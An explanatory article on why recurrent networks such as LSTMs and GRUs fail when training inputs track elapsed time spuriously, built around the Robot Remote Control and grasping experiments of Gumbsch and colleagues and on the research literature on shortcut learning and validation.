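# Why recurrent networks fail when an input stops tracking elapsed time

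## What does it mean for an input to track elapsed time, and when is that misleading?

Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next, can come to depend on how long the sequence has been running, even when time is irrelevant to the task. For example, suppose a simulated agent moves randomly around a room for fifty steps, and its movements start tiny and grow on average with each step until they reach full size at the fiftieth. A push of a given strength moves the agent as far at step 3 as at step 47, but someone who saw only the strength of the pushes could roughly guess how much time had passed.

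Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, trained several recurrent networks on recordings of this kind to predict how the positions in the simulation would change. The common designs did this well on new recordings with growing pushes and much worse on recordings without the trend. This study is still the clearest controlled evidence that recurrent networks fail in this way. The concepts needed to describe the failure are more general, mostly older, and do not depend on the experiment.

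### What a recurrent network computes

At step t the network receives an input x_t. For the agent, this is a short list of numbers: the positions visible at that moment and the current push. The network combines x_t with a vector h_{t-1} left over from the step before, and returns an output y_t (the predicted change in the positions) together with a new vector h_t to take along:

(y_t, h_t) = f(x_t, h_{t-1})

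The carried vector h_t is the hidden state, which some papers call the latent state. The function f and its learned weights are the same at every step, and the network has no built-in clock. Anything the network retains about the past, including how many steps have passed, must therefore be stored in h_t, which for the agent is eight numbers.

Recurrent networks differ in how they compute the new state from the old one. The simplest common design goes back to *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). An Elman network feeds a copy of its hidden state back in with the next input. The new state is h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), where W and U are matrices of learned weights and g keeps the result within bounds. The network therefore recomputes every entry of the state at every step.

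The two designs that most people now use instead are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). As Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out, both keep the old content and add to it, where the older kind of unit replaces it. A GRU computes a candidate state h̃_t and mixes it with the previous one, entry by entry:

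h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t-1} + z_t · h̃_t

The vector z_t is a gate whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current input and the previous state. An entry near 0 keeps the old value, and an entry near 1 replaces it.

An LSTM stores its memory in a separate vector called the cell. It has one gate for forgetting and another for writing, so the network can control each independently. A third gate controls how much of the cell passes to the output.

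Elman built his recurrent network as an alternative to a common way of handling sequences at the time, which was to lay the whole sequence out side by side, with the first event in the first slot and the second in the second. The patterns 011100000 and 000111000 are then quite different inputs, although the second is just the first shifted two steps later. Elman wanted time to enter only through its effect on the processing. A recurrent network therefore does not receive its absolute position in the sequence, but it can reconstruct that position, and training will push it to do so if this lowers the training error.

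### Why the network needs a memory

The network needs its hidden state h_t because each input leaves out something that affects the next step. There is a computer in the agent's room, and once the agent has reached it, every push also moves a robot in another room. The input gives the positions of the agent and the robot, but not whether the agent controls the robot. The same input can therefore lead to different next steps, depending on whether the agent has already reached the computer.

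This is partial observability: the observations carry only part of the information about the state of the world. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, put the condition in terms of prediction. The latest observation o_t and action a_t give a different forecast from the one that the whole history gives (leaving out rewards, which their version includes):

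Pr(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) ≠ Pr(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t, …, o_0, a_0)

One example is a version of the game Battleship in which the player learns only whether the last shot hit. A player without memory cannot even avoid firing at the same square twice. The history keeps getting longer, so it is convenient to compress it into a fixed-size vector and update that vector at each step, as a recurrent network does.

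Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, describe recurrent networks as the typical choice for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) under partial observability. They found that the recurrent part often needs no training. It supported recall over hundreds of steps with its weights frozen at random values and only the surrounding layers trained. So a hidden state holds traces of past inputs before training has separated relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. If the inputs drift with time, the traces presumably drift too.

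For the agent's task, the only information the network needs beyond its input at each step is whether the agent has reached the computer.

### When a link with time is spurious

Write s_t for the true state of the world at step t, including the part that the network cannot see. A spurious temporal correlation exists when the inputs vary with elapsed time in the training data in a way that other data need not share,

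p_train(x_t, t) ≠ p_new(x_t, t),

while the rule from input and true state to correct output is the same in both and makes no mention of t:

p_train(y_t | x_t, s_t) = p_new(y_t | x_t, s_t).

The growing pushes satisfy both conditions, as would an input that switched at a fixed moment. In a second set of recordings from the same 2021 study, a robot gripper always first touches its object at the fifth step, though the mechanics don't require this.

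*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2026) defines machine learning's general terms for such changes over whole sequences. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the output given the input does not. Under concept drift, the second distribution changes too. The agent's situation is a case of covariate shift when the input is the complete sequence, because the full run of positions and pushes determines whether the agent has reached the computer.

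An agent that barely moves at first will seldom reach the computer early unless it starts beside it. The robot is therefore probably less likely to be under control at an early step in the training recordings than in recordings with full-sized pushes from the start. As a result, the same input at a single step can go with a given output more often in one data set than in the other, even though the physics is identical, so the definition has to mention the true state as well as the input.

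An input that tracks elapsed time is easy to confuse with one that is correlated with its own past. A room's temperature is close to what it was a minute ago, no matter when the recording began, so it can be highly predictable from step to step without indicating how much time has passed. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies this kind of correlation and finds that simple recurrent networks build a memory when the task depends on the previous input more strongly than the current input is correlated with it.

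The other is correlation with the calendar date. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) uses the phrase "spurious temporal correlations" for datasets whose true and false news items come from different periods, so that the date or the event discussed reveals the label. The structure is the same, but time is not measured from the start of the sequence.

Whether any of these correlations is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it connects the target with a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in the sampling of the data. The correlation involving the agent's growing pushes is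 of the second kind, because the pushes come from the program that generated the recordings. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) offers a looser test that suits this case well, in which a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

Elapsed time is sometimes useful for prediction. If the agent ran on a battery, the same push would move it less far at step 47 than at step 3, and a network that ignored the difference would make worse predictions. But elapsed time would only be a proxy for charge. A network that had learned to count steps would predict well as long as every recording began with a full battery, and would make errors when a recording began with a half-empty one. Whether counting steps is a mistake here depends on which recordings the network will have to handle.

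In a cleaner example, Elman trained a network on strings of letters in which one vowel always followed b, two followed d and three followed g. The trained network could predict when the next consonant was due, which depends on the number of steps since the last consonant, not since the string began.

*RynnValue* (2026) concerns models that estimate a robot's progress towards its goal from several video frames. In an orderly recording, progress rises with time, so a model can produce a smooth, plausible curve from each frame's position in the sequence, although it is meant to judge progress from what the frames show. The curve will then keep rising even when the robot fails or loses ground. These models use attention rather than recurrence, so the problem is not limited to recurrent networks.

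### Two kinds of unseen data

A network that predicts well on its training distribution by exploiting a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. At least three features can tell them apart: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard network learned to use position. New pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, because all three features classify them correctly. When position no longer predicted the category, the network's performance fell to chance.

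Gumbsch and colleagues used two kinds of unseen data. Their test set consists of new recordings from the program that made the training data, so the pushes still grow over time. Their generalisation set has the same room, computer, robot and physics, but the pushes are random with no trend. Error on this second set is called out-of-distribution error because the data come from a different distribution than the training data. A network that has learned the physics and one that relies on the pushes growing may perform equally well on the test set.

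A model's error can be much higher on data without a misleading cue than on data with it, even when the cue is unrelated to elapsed time. Wang (2026), in *When Dynamics Models Read the Wrong Time Steps*, simulated gear drives and trained models to estimate how badly a tooth was damaged. In the training data, the damaged units ran gently, so a smooth, low speed predicted damage. One attention-based model had an average error of 0.052 on unseen data with this bias and 0.404 on data without it. The cue was present throughout each recording, but as with cues tied to elapsed time, the ordinary test error did not reveal the problem.

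This failure differs from overfitting to too few examples. A network that overfits has learned accidents of its particular training set, so it does well on that set and badly on the test set, and more examples of the same kind usually reduce the problem. A shortcut also works on ordinary test data, so testing on them does not reveal it. Gumbsch and colleagues write that some of their networks overfit to spurious temporal dependencies, but they are using the word loosely, since those networks had 6,400 training sequences and made small errors on 6,400 unseen ones. The pushes grew in all the training recordings and would have grown in any further recordings from the same program. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about large data sets in general, where systematic biases persist even after the number of examples has grown by orders of magnitude.

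## What happened when the correlation was removed?

Gumbsch and colleagues used Robot Remote Control, their simulation of the agent and the robot, to compare the common recurrent networks with GateL0RD, a network they designed. GateL0RD's gates can close completely, leaving the hidden state unchanged. The comparison depends on removing the trend from the pushes, which also changed several other things about the recordings.

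### The recordings and the training

Positions in both rooms run from −1 to 1 in each direction. The computer always stands in the same place, while the agent and the robot start each recording at random positions. Once the agent comes within 0.1 of the computer, it gains control of the robot. A push has one component for each direction of movement, and the program draws both at random between −1 and 1.

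For the training recordings, the program then multiplied each push by a factor that rose linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 1 at the fiftieth. It did not scale the pushes in the generalisation set. Each kind of data had three splits of 6,400 recordings, for training, choosing settings and testing. The agent gained control of the robot in half the recordings of each kind.

In every network, three small layers processed the input, another small network set the starting hidden state from the first input, and a final linear layer predicted the changes in the four coordinates. Only the recurrent part differed between designs.

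Gumbsch and colleagues trained each design 20 times, from different random starting weights. At first the networks received the true positions at almost every step. Over roughly the first 2,000 passes through the training data, the networks' own predictions gradually replaced the true positions, until only about 2% of the positions they received were true. For the final measurement, a network received the first observation and all fifty pushes, and had to work out the rest of the recording from its own earlier predictions, so a mistake at step 5 affects step 6 and later steps. After the first step, the pushes are also the only input that comes from the recording, and the pushes contain the trend in the training data.

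### The errors on the two sets

The table gives each design's mean squared error after full training. This is the average squared difference between predicted and true coordinates. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 20 runs. Gumbsch and colleagues do not specify how they averaged over coordinates. If they took the mean over all four coordinates and all steps, the square roots in the last two columns are typical errors per coordinate, in rooms 2 units wide.

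| Network | Test set | Generalisation set | Ratio | Typical error, test | Typical error, generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 0.00064 ± 0.00036 | 0.0062 ± 0.0040 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.079 |
| GRU | 0.00030 ± 0.00036 | 0.0118 ± 0.0058 | 39 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| LSTM | 0.00018 ± 0.00013 | 0.0173 ± 0.0058 | 96 | 0.013 | 0.132 |
| Clockwork RNN | 0.00056 ± 0.00015 | 0.0331 ± 0.0128 | 59 | 0.024 | 0.182 |
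| GateL0RD | 0.00015 ± 0.00010 | 0.0011 ± 0.0007 | 7 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

When the pushes grow, the LSTM's typical error is less than 1% of the room's width. When they don't grow, it is 0.13, more than the distance at which the agent takes control of the robot. An error of that size along both axes puts the predicted position almost 0.19 from the true one.

Among the three common designs, the LSTM is the most accurate on the test set, followed by the GRU and then the Elman network. This order is reversed on the generalisation set, so anyone who chose among the three by test error would have picked the one that did worst once the trend was gone.

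The ratios depend heavily on the very small test errors in the first column. If the LSTM had been only as accurate as the Elman network on the test set, the same generalisation error would have given a ratio of 27 instead of 96. The generalisation errors are a better guide to how well a network can predict without the trend. The LSTM's generalisation error is nearly three times the Elman network's and 16 times GateL0RD's.

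GateL0RD's advantage on the test set is much less certain. Gumbsch and colleagues write that it outperforms all the other networks there, but it leads the LSTM by 0.00003, and both networks' results vary between runs by several times that amount. With 20 runs each, a gap this small could easily be chance. On the generalisation set, the gap between the two is far larger than either network's variation between runs.

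GateL0RD's error still rose sevenfold. Gumbsch and colleagues say it ignores spurious temporal dependencies, which is a stronger claim than this result alone supports. Harder recordings may explain some of the rise, but they would then also explain some of the rise in the other networks' errors.

Squaring also gives large errors a heavy weight. The LSTM's average of 0.0173 could therefore come from moderate errors in every recording, or from a minority of recordings in which the network missed the moment when the agent gained control and kept predicting that the robot would stand still.

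For the GRU and the LSTM, the generalisation error increased over the course of training, while the training loss fell steadily once the networks had to rely mostly on their own predictions. In the later passes, they seem to have learned something that holds only when the pushes grow. If they had merely not finished learning how pushes move things, more training should have reduced the error on both kinds of recording.

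### A network that updates on a schedule

The Clockwork RNN (Koutník and colleagues, 2014) divides the hidden state into groups of entries, and each group changes only at fixed intervals. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a version in which one group changed at every step, one at every fourth and one at every eighth. They expected these fixed intervals to suit the task badly because the agent can gain control of the robot at any step.

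The Clockwork RNN was about as accurate as the Elman network on the test set, but it had the largest error of any network on the generalisation set, nearly twice the LSTM's. Leaving part of the hidden state unchanged at most steps is evidently not enough to prevent the failure. It probably matters whether an entry changes in response to an event or because it is scheduled to. A fixed schedule may even make elapsed time easier to track, since the step number determines which entries change, and the other networks have no such signal.

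However, the comparison is not quite even. Gumbsch and colleagues trained the Clockwork RNN for 20,000 passes because it had not fully converged after 10,000. Longer training made the GRU and the LSTM worse on the generalisation set, and it could have made the Clockwork RNN worse too.

*Developing hierarchical anticipations* (2022), which builds a larger learning system around GateL0RD, also contrasts fixed time scales with updates at event boundaries, the moments when one situation gives way to another. It takes the idea from theories of how people divide their experience into events. The contrast gives a reason to expect fixed update schedules to do badly in tasks like this one, but the measured difference between the Clockwork RNN and GateL0RD comes from the 2021 experiment.

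### Planning with the trained networks

Gumbsch and colleagues also used the networks to plan. The agent had fifty steps to reach the computer and then steer the robot to within 0.15 of a goal. A planning program called iCEM tried 256 sequences of pushes in each round of its search, used the network to predict where each would take the robot, and improved the sequences that ended closest to the goal. If the network is wrong about when the agent gains control, a plan that it predicts will end near the goal can leave the robot where it started.

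Plans made with GateL0RD succeeded most often. Gumbsch and colleagues report the success rates only as curves, so the size of this advantage can't be read as precisely as in the table of errors.

The planning result is also less direct evidence about elapsed time. The planner was so sensitive to prediction errors that the agent often narrowly missed the computer or stepped over it without activating the robot, so Gumbsch and colleagues increased the distance from which the agent could take control by half. The planner's search also starts from pushes that change smoothly from one step to the next, whereas the pushes in both sets of recordings vary independently in direction. The networks therefore faced a third kind of data, and success on it depends on more than whether a network has learned to expect growing pushes.

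### Is it the learning rate, or the new data?

The poor results could have come from the settings rather than from the networks. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Gumbsch and colleagues had chosen it by the error on recordings with growing pushes, which gave 0.005 for every network except the Clockwork RNN. They then tried three values again for the Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM, this time choosing by the error on recordings without the trend. The best value was 0.001 for all three networks.

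With this setting, the GRU and the LSTM did better on the generalisation set than before, but GateL0RD still had the lowest error, even though it had not been retuned. The comparison favoured the GRU and the LSTM, because in practice someone who has only recordings with the trend cannot choose a learning rate by the error on recordings without it.

Ordinary tuning had favoured 0.005, which did worse than 0.001 once the trend was gone, so part of the gap in the table comes from the tuning. It is hard to judge how much, because Gumbsch and colleagues show the retuned networks over 5,000 passes and the main comparison over 10,000. The GRU and the LSTM got worse with longer training, so some of their improvement may come from stopping earlier. The new runs also covered only 10 sets of starting weights instead of 20.

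GateL0RD might also be better at predicting recordings with full-sized pushes. To check this, Gumbsch and colleagues trained the networks from the start on pushes without a trend and tested them on pushes of the same kind. After 5,000 passes, the GRU and the LSTM were about as accurate as GateL0RD.

This is the more important of the two checks. It shows that a GRU or LSTM with only eight numbers in its hidden state can learn the task well when the training pushes are full-sized throughout, so the failure must come from what these networks learned, or did not learn, from the recordings with growing pushes. But those recordings differ from the full-sized ones in more than the trend in push size.

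### What else changed along with the trend

The pushes in the generalisation set are on average about twice as strong as those in the training recordings, because the factor in training averages one half. Full-sized pushes occur in training only near the end of a recording. No training recording contains fifty of them in a row, or even one at the start.

Stronger pushes also carry the agent further. Suppose that the agent moves in proportion to each push and that the pushes are independent in direction. Its mean squared distance from where it started is then, after t steps, proportional to

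f_1² + f_2² + … + f_t²

where f_s is the factor at step s. Averaged over the fifty steps, this sum is about 4.3 for the growing factors and 25.5 when every factor is 1. The agent's mean squared distance from its start is therefore about six times as large in the generalisation set. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores the edges of the rooms and the balancing of the recordings.

A network whose errors were always the same percentage of the distance travelled would then have about six times the mean squared error on the generalisation set, even if it ignored elapsed time. GateL0RD's sevenfold increase is close to that, and the Elman network's tenfold increase is not much larger. The increases for the GRU, the Clockwork RNN and the LSTM are much too large to explain this way. The size of the pushes could still affect these networks in a less regular way. If a network adds up traces of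 past pushes in its hidden state, for example, a long run of strong pushes could produce hidden states that never occurred in training. Its predictions might then be badly wrong even if it had never learned to count steps.

The positions differ too. An agent that moves further is more often far from its starting point, and once it has control, the same applies to the robot. Some combinations of positions that are common in the generalisation set are probably rare in the training data.

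Agents in the generalisation set probably also gain control of the robot earlier. By the same estimate, an agent with full-sized pushes has typically moved about nine times as far after ten steps as one with growing pushes, but only 1.7 times as far after fifty. Agents in the generalisation set therefore have a much better chance of reaching the computer early. Gumbsch and colleagues balanced how many recordings include control of the robot, but they do not mention matching when that control begins.

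An earlier start would make the recordings harder in two ways. The robot would move during more of the fifty steps, so errors would have more time to build up. And a network that had learned to predict control mainly late in a recording would tend to miss an early start. Missing it would be a real case of relying on elapsed time, but it would come from the timing of the start, and only indirectly from the growing pushes.

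Gumbsch and colleagues say the other networks' performance likely drops more when the pushes change because these networks store information such as the pushes in the hidden state, even though they could read it directly from the input. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a general difficulty with strong pushes. Recordings with the same mix of strong and weak pushes in random order would help distinguish the two, but the experiment included none, so it remains uncertain how much of the failure comes from elapsed time itself.

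### A gripper that always grasps at the fifth step

Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the comparison in a more realistic simulation, Fetch Pick&Place, in which a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to pick up and move a box. The networks received the positions of the gripper, its fingers and the box, but not their speeds or the box's orientation. Each network's hidden state had 16 entries.

A planning program with access to the simulator had generated the movements, so nobody had imposed a trend on them. The link with time came from how Gumbsch and colleagues selected the recordings. For training, they kept only recordings in which the gripper first touched the box at step 5 of 25 and the box had not moved before then. They trained the networks on 3,200 of these and tested them on another 640. To test generalisation, they used 3,200 recordings in which the grasp came later, between steps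 6 and 10.

Other experimenters have deliberately removed regularities like this one. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), an agent has to detect laps, which it could do by timing them if they were all alike. The task therefore varies the number of laps from two to six and the length of each from 10 to 60 steps, and adds pauses of random length. The grasping experiment instead fixes the time of an event in training and then moves it.

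On the test set all the networks made very small errors, and the LSTM was slightly more accurate than GateL0RD. When the grasp came later, all the networks made much larger errors, but GateL0RD's rose the least. This supports the first experiment usefully because the movements were more natural and the link with time was different. But Gumbsch and colleagues again give the results only as curves, so there are no exact ratios to compare with those for Robot Remote Control.

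Moving the grasp changed other things here too. A later grasp probably means that the gripper started further from the box or took a different path to it, and in training no approach had lasted beyond the fifth step. The networks may have made errors because a longer approach was unfamiliar, rather than because they had learned that the grasp comes at step 5. A later grasp also leaves less time for moving the box, with 15 steps remaining after a grasp at step 10 compared with 20 after a grasp at step 5. If carrying is the harder part to predict, this should have reduced the errors, but they went up.

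## Why can the test error stay low while the out-of-distribution error rises?

When an input tracks elapsed time in both the training and test sets, the test error doesn't measure how the network performs when the input stops tracking time. The network can come to depend on time for two reasons. In some data, elapsed time carries information about the answer that the other inputs lack, so a network that minimises its training error should use it. In other data, time adds no information, but some inputs never occur at certain times, so the data don't determine how the network should respond to them at those times.

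Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) distinguish misspecification from underspecification in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In misspecification, the training objective itself conflicts with doing well on out-of-distribution data. In underspecification, many solutions meet the objective equally well but differ on such data.

### When time helps to predict the answer

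Suppose an experimenter records all the brain responses to one kind of picture in one block and all the responses to another kind in the next. The brain signal is noisy, but the recording time identifies the kind of picture almost perfectly. A small least-squares calculation shows what happens when a model can use both the signal and the time.

Let the answer y have mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives a true signal a and a clock feature c, which follows the answer only because of how someone collected the data:

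a = y + u, where u has variance 1

c = y + v, where v has variance 0.1

The noises u and v have mean 0 and are independent of y and of each other. The model predicts w_a a + w_c c, so its error on one example is

(1 − w_a − w_c) y − w_a u − w_c v

and its mean squared error is

(1 − w_a − w_c)² + w_a² + 0.1 w_c².

With the true signal alone, w_c is 0 and the error is (1 − w_a)² + w_a², which has a minimum of 0.50 at w_a = 1/2.

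With both features, write r for 1 − w_a − w_c. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives w_a = r and 0.1 w_c = r, so w_c = 10r. Substituting these into the definition of r gives r = 1 − 11r, so r = 1/12. The weights are therefore 1/12 on the true signal and 10/12 on the clock, and the error is

(1/12)² + (1/12)² + 0.1 (10/12)² = 12/144 ≈ 0.083.

Now let the clock feature become independent of y but keep its variance of 1.1. With the same weights, the error is

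(1 − w_a)² + w_a² + 1.1 w_c² = (121 + 1 + 110)/144 ≈ 1.61.

The model now does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. A model that had used only the true signal would still have an error of 0.50.

These weights are the best possible for the training distribution, and more data from it would only determine them more precisely. The clock alone would have given an error of 0.091, so the true signal adds very little once the clock is available. The relevant features here are noisier than the spurious ones, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists as one of the conditions under which models tend to learn shortcuts.

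Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar example, in which one feature causes the answer and the other is a consequence of it. When the variance of the noise in the answer is 10, least squares puts a weight of 10/11 on the consequence and 1/11 on the cause. They let the consequence take any value in new data, so the error of a model that uses it has no upper limit.

### When time adds nothing but the data have gaps

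In the robot simulation, the step number adds no information beyond the positions, the push and whether the agent controls the robot. But the size of the pushes is strongly correlated with time.

To see how strongly, treat the factor s that scales the pushes as running evenly from 0 to 1. One component of a push then has size m = s·v, where v is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of s. Both s and v have mean 1/2, mean square 1/3 and variance 1/12. This gives

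Cov(m, s) = E[v] · Var(s) = 1/2 · 1/12 = 1/24

Var(m) = E[s²] E[v²] − (E[s] E[v])² = 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144

and the correlation is

(1/24) / √(7/144 · 1/12) = √(3/7) ≈ 0.65.

The length of the whole two-dimensional push has a higher correlation with time, about 0.80.

The factor reaches 1 at the last step, so training covers the full range of push sizes. The generalisation set has the same overall range but contains new combinations of size and time, which a comparison of the ranges alone would miss. At a step with factor s, both components of every training push lie between −s and s. In the generalisation set, each component is uniform between −1 and 1, so it falls within that range with probability s, and both do with probability s². The average of s² over a recording is 1/3, so about two thirds of the pushes in the generalisation set are outside the training range for their step. At the tenth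 step, the share is 97%.

The training data don't determine what to predict for those pushes. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the agent moves by exactly the amount of the push. One rule predicts just that. Another predicts the same movement but never lets either component exceed s. The two rules agree on every training recording and every test recording, and both have an error of exactly zero. On the generalisation set, the second rule's mean squared error per component is the average of (v − s)² over the cases where v is larger than s:

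∫ (1 − s)³/3 ds = 1/12, with s running from 0 to 1.

Predicting no movement would give an error of 1/3, the largest a sensible person would accept. This rule's error is a quarter of that, and no test on growing pushes could detect it. Nobody has shown that an LSTM learns this rule. It only illustrates how loosely the data constrain what a network can learn.

The robot experiment may not be a pure case of this kind. The networks worked mostly from their own, slightly wrong predictions of the positions, which may not show clearly whether the agent reached the computer. If control is rarer early in the training recordings, as seems likely, elapsed time is useful evidence of whether it did, just like the clock feature in the least-squares example. Gumbsch and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributed.

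### Why a network might prefer the time-dependent rule

When several rules fit the data, the out-of-distribution error depends on which one training finds. Most research on this concerns images and artificial data rather than elapsed time, but its results are fairly specific.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The trained networks used only the digit, and shuffling the photographs hardly changed their predictions. In artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy, even though more complex features allowed 100%.

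A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when that feature is no simpler than the true one. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the true feature is easy to use and sufficient. The classifiers still relied on a spurious feature that was right only most of the time. One reason is that the first training steps average over all the examples, so they add weight to anything that usually agrees with the label. As the classifier improves, the corrections shrink, and the ratio of the unwanted weight to the useful weight falls very slowly, roughly as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving this ratio a second time would take the square of the number of steps that the first halving took.

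In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They made a less reliable feature easier to extract by scaling it up, and found that networks could come to rely on it more than on the more reliable feature. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. When measuring the bias, Hermann and colleagues subtracted the reliance that an ideal classifier would show, because using a correlated feature is sometimes correct. In the least-squares example, all of the model's reliance on the clock would be justified in this sense.

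Later work has qualified the idea that networks ignore the harder feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show theoretically that networks learn both kinds of feature in ordinary training, and learn the spurious one faster when its correlation is stronger. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks trained on the pictures of digits and vehicles do respond to the photographs when only their top-ranked components are kept. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, can shift a network's preference from one half of such pictures to the other, but that with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple half.

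The most exact account so far treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give each rule a fixed cost L, for describing the rule, and a cost D per example for the information it fails to predict. With N examples the total is

L + N · D.

A complex but more accurate rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

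In experiments on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, the amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts. With more data, the networks first switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. When the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, the networks switched from shape to watermarks with still more data and became less robust.

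Under the formula, enough data will always favour a clock feature that is more accurate than the true signal. With the growing pushes, however, a rule that uses time and one that ignores it can both fit the data perfectly. Their values of D are then equal, so only L determines which rule is favoured, regardless of the amount of data.

A preference for simplicity may not prevent the failure, because the rule without time, which looks simpler to a person, may not be easier for a network to learn. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's difficulty by how quickly a particular learner acquires it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) likewise finds that spurious features harm a model only when they are easier for that model than the true ones. A time-dependent rule could be easy for an LSTM and hard for GateL0RD. This would fit their very different errors on the same generalisation set, but the 2021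 study did not measure how easily each network learns either rule.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur very often, rather than simple patterns as such. In natural data, very frequent patterns also tend to be simple. The pushes grow in every training recording, so on this view too, their growth would be a strong candidate for what the network learns.

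### Why longer training can make the error worse

The least-squares model can also show how the two errors come apart during training. Start both weights at zero and repeatedly adjust them by gradient descent, with steps of 0.01 times the slope of half the mean squared error. The weights and errors then develop as follows:

| Steps | Weight on true signal | Weight on clock | Error with the link | Error without it |
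|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.085 | 1.45 |
| Limit | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 1.61 |

At first both features help, and both errors fall. After about 40 steps, most of the remaining improvement comes from relying more on the clock and, later, less on the noisier signal. The test error, measured with the link intact, keeps falling, while the out-of-distribution error, measured without it, more than doubles.

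A gap in the data can also raise the out-of-distribution error, though it does not steadily push the network towards relying on the clock. Every weight change that improves the fit on familiar combinations of input and time also alters the predictions for unfamiliar ones, and no training example corrects those predictions. Either mechanism could explain why the GRU and the LSTM got worse on the generalisation set during training.

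*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) reports a similar divergence in small networks trained on handwritten digits with one coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before a lasting gap opened. In other runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the gap opened early or never. The number of training steps alone did not predict when the gap would appear.

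Longer training does not always raise the out-of-distribution error. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a network trained on photographs of faces reached 95% accuracy on familiar data and 20% on shifted data within its first iterations. Accuracy on the shifted data then recovered a little but stayed below 50%. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), accuracy on unfamiliar views of objects kept rising long after accuracy on familiar views had levelled off, in runs of up to 1,000 passes through the data. Nagarajan and colleagues' result also implies a slow improvement. So long training can produce the rise that Gumbsch and colleagues observed, but it won't necessarily do so in every task.

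### Why validation data select the shortcut

Most people use the error on validation data, which they hold back from training, to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. If the validation data come from the same source as the training data, the input tracks elapsed time in them too.

Suppose someone has several versions of the least-squares model, each with a different weight k on the clock and the best possible weight on the true signal for that k, which is (1 − k)/2. Substituting these into the earlier formulas gives

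error with the link: (1 − k)²/2 + 0.1k²

error without the link: 0.5 + 1.6k²

Between k = 0 and k = 10/12, the test error falls as k increases, while the out-of-distribution error rises. Ranking these models by validation error therefore puts them in exactly the wrong order and selects the worst. A larger validation set would make that wrong choice more certain. Early stopping, which ends training once the validation error stops improving, fails for the same reason. In the table above, the validation error is still falling long after the model's best point at 40 steps.

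When the problem is a gap in the data, validation gives the same score to the rule that ignores time and the rule that caps each push, so the choice between them depends on accidental differences in fit. If the time-dependent rule is slightly easier for the network to fit, those differences will tend to favour that shortcut.

Teney and colleagues found such reversals in real image data. They took networks trained on tissue images and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes. Within most networks, accuracy on the familiar data rose slightly with more passes while accuracy on the shifted data fell. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and plotted only the models trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse relationships to varying degrees in four of five other data sets, and concluded that in such cases validation on familiar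 data is poorly suited to both early stopping and choosing models.

In the robot experiment, too, the learning rate that scored better in ordinary validation did worse once the trend was gone. The alternative is to choose by error on held-out data from the new distribution, which *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) calls oracle validation.

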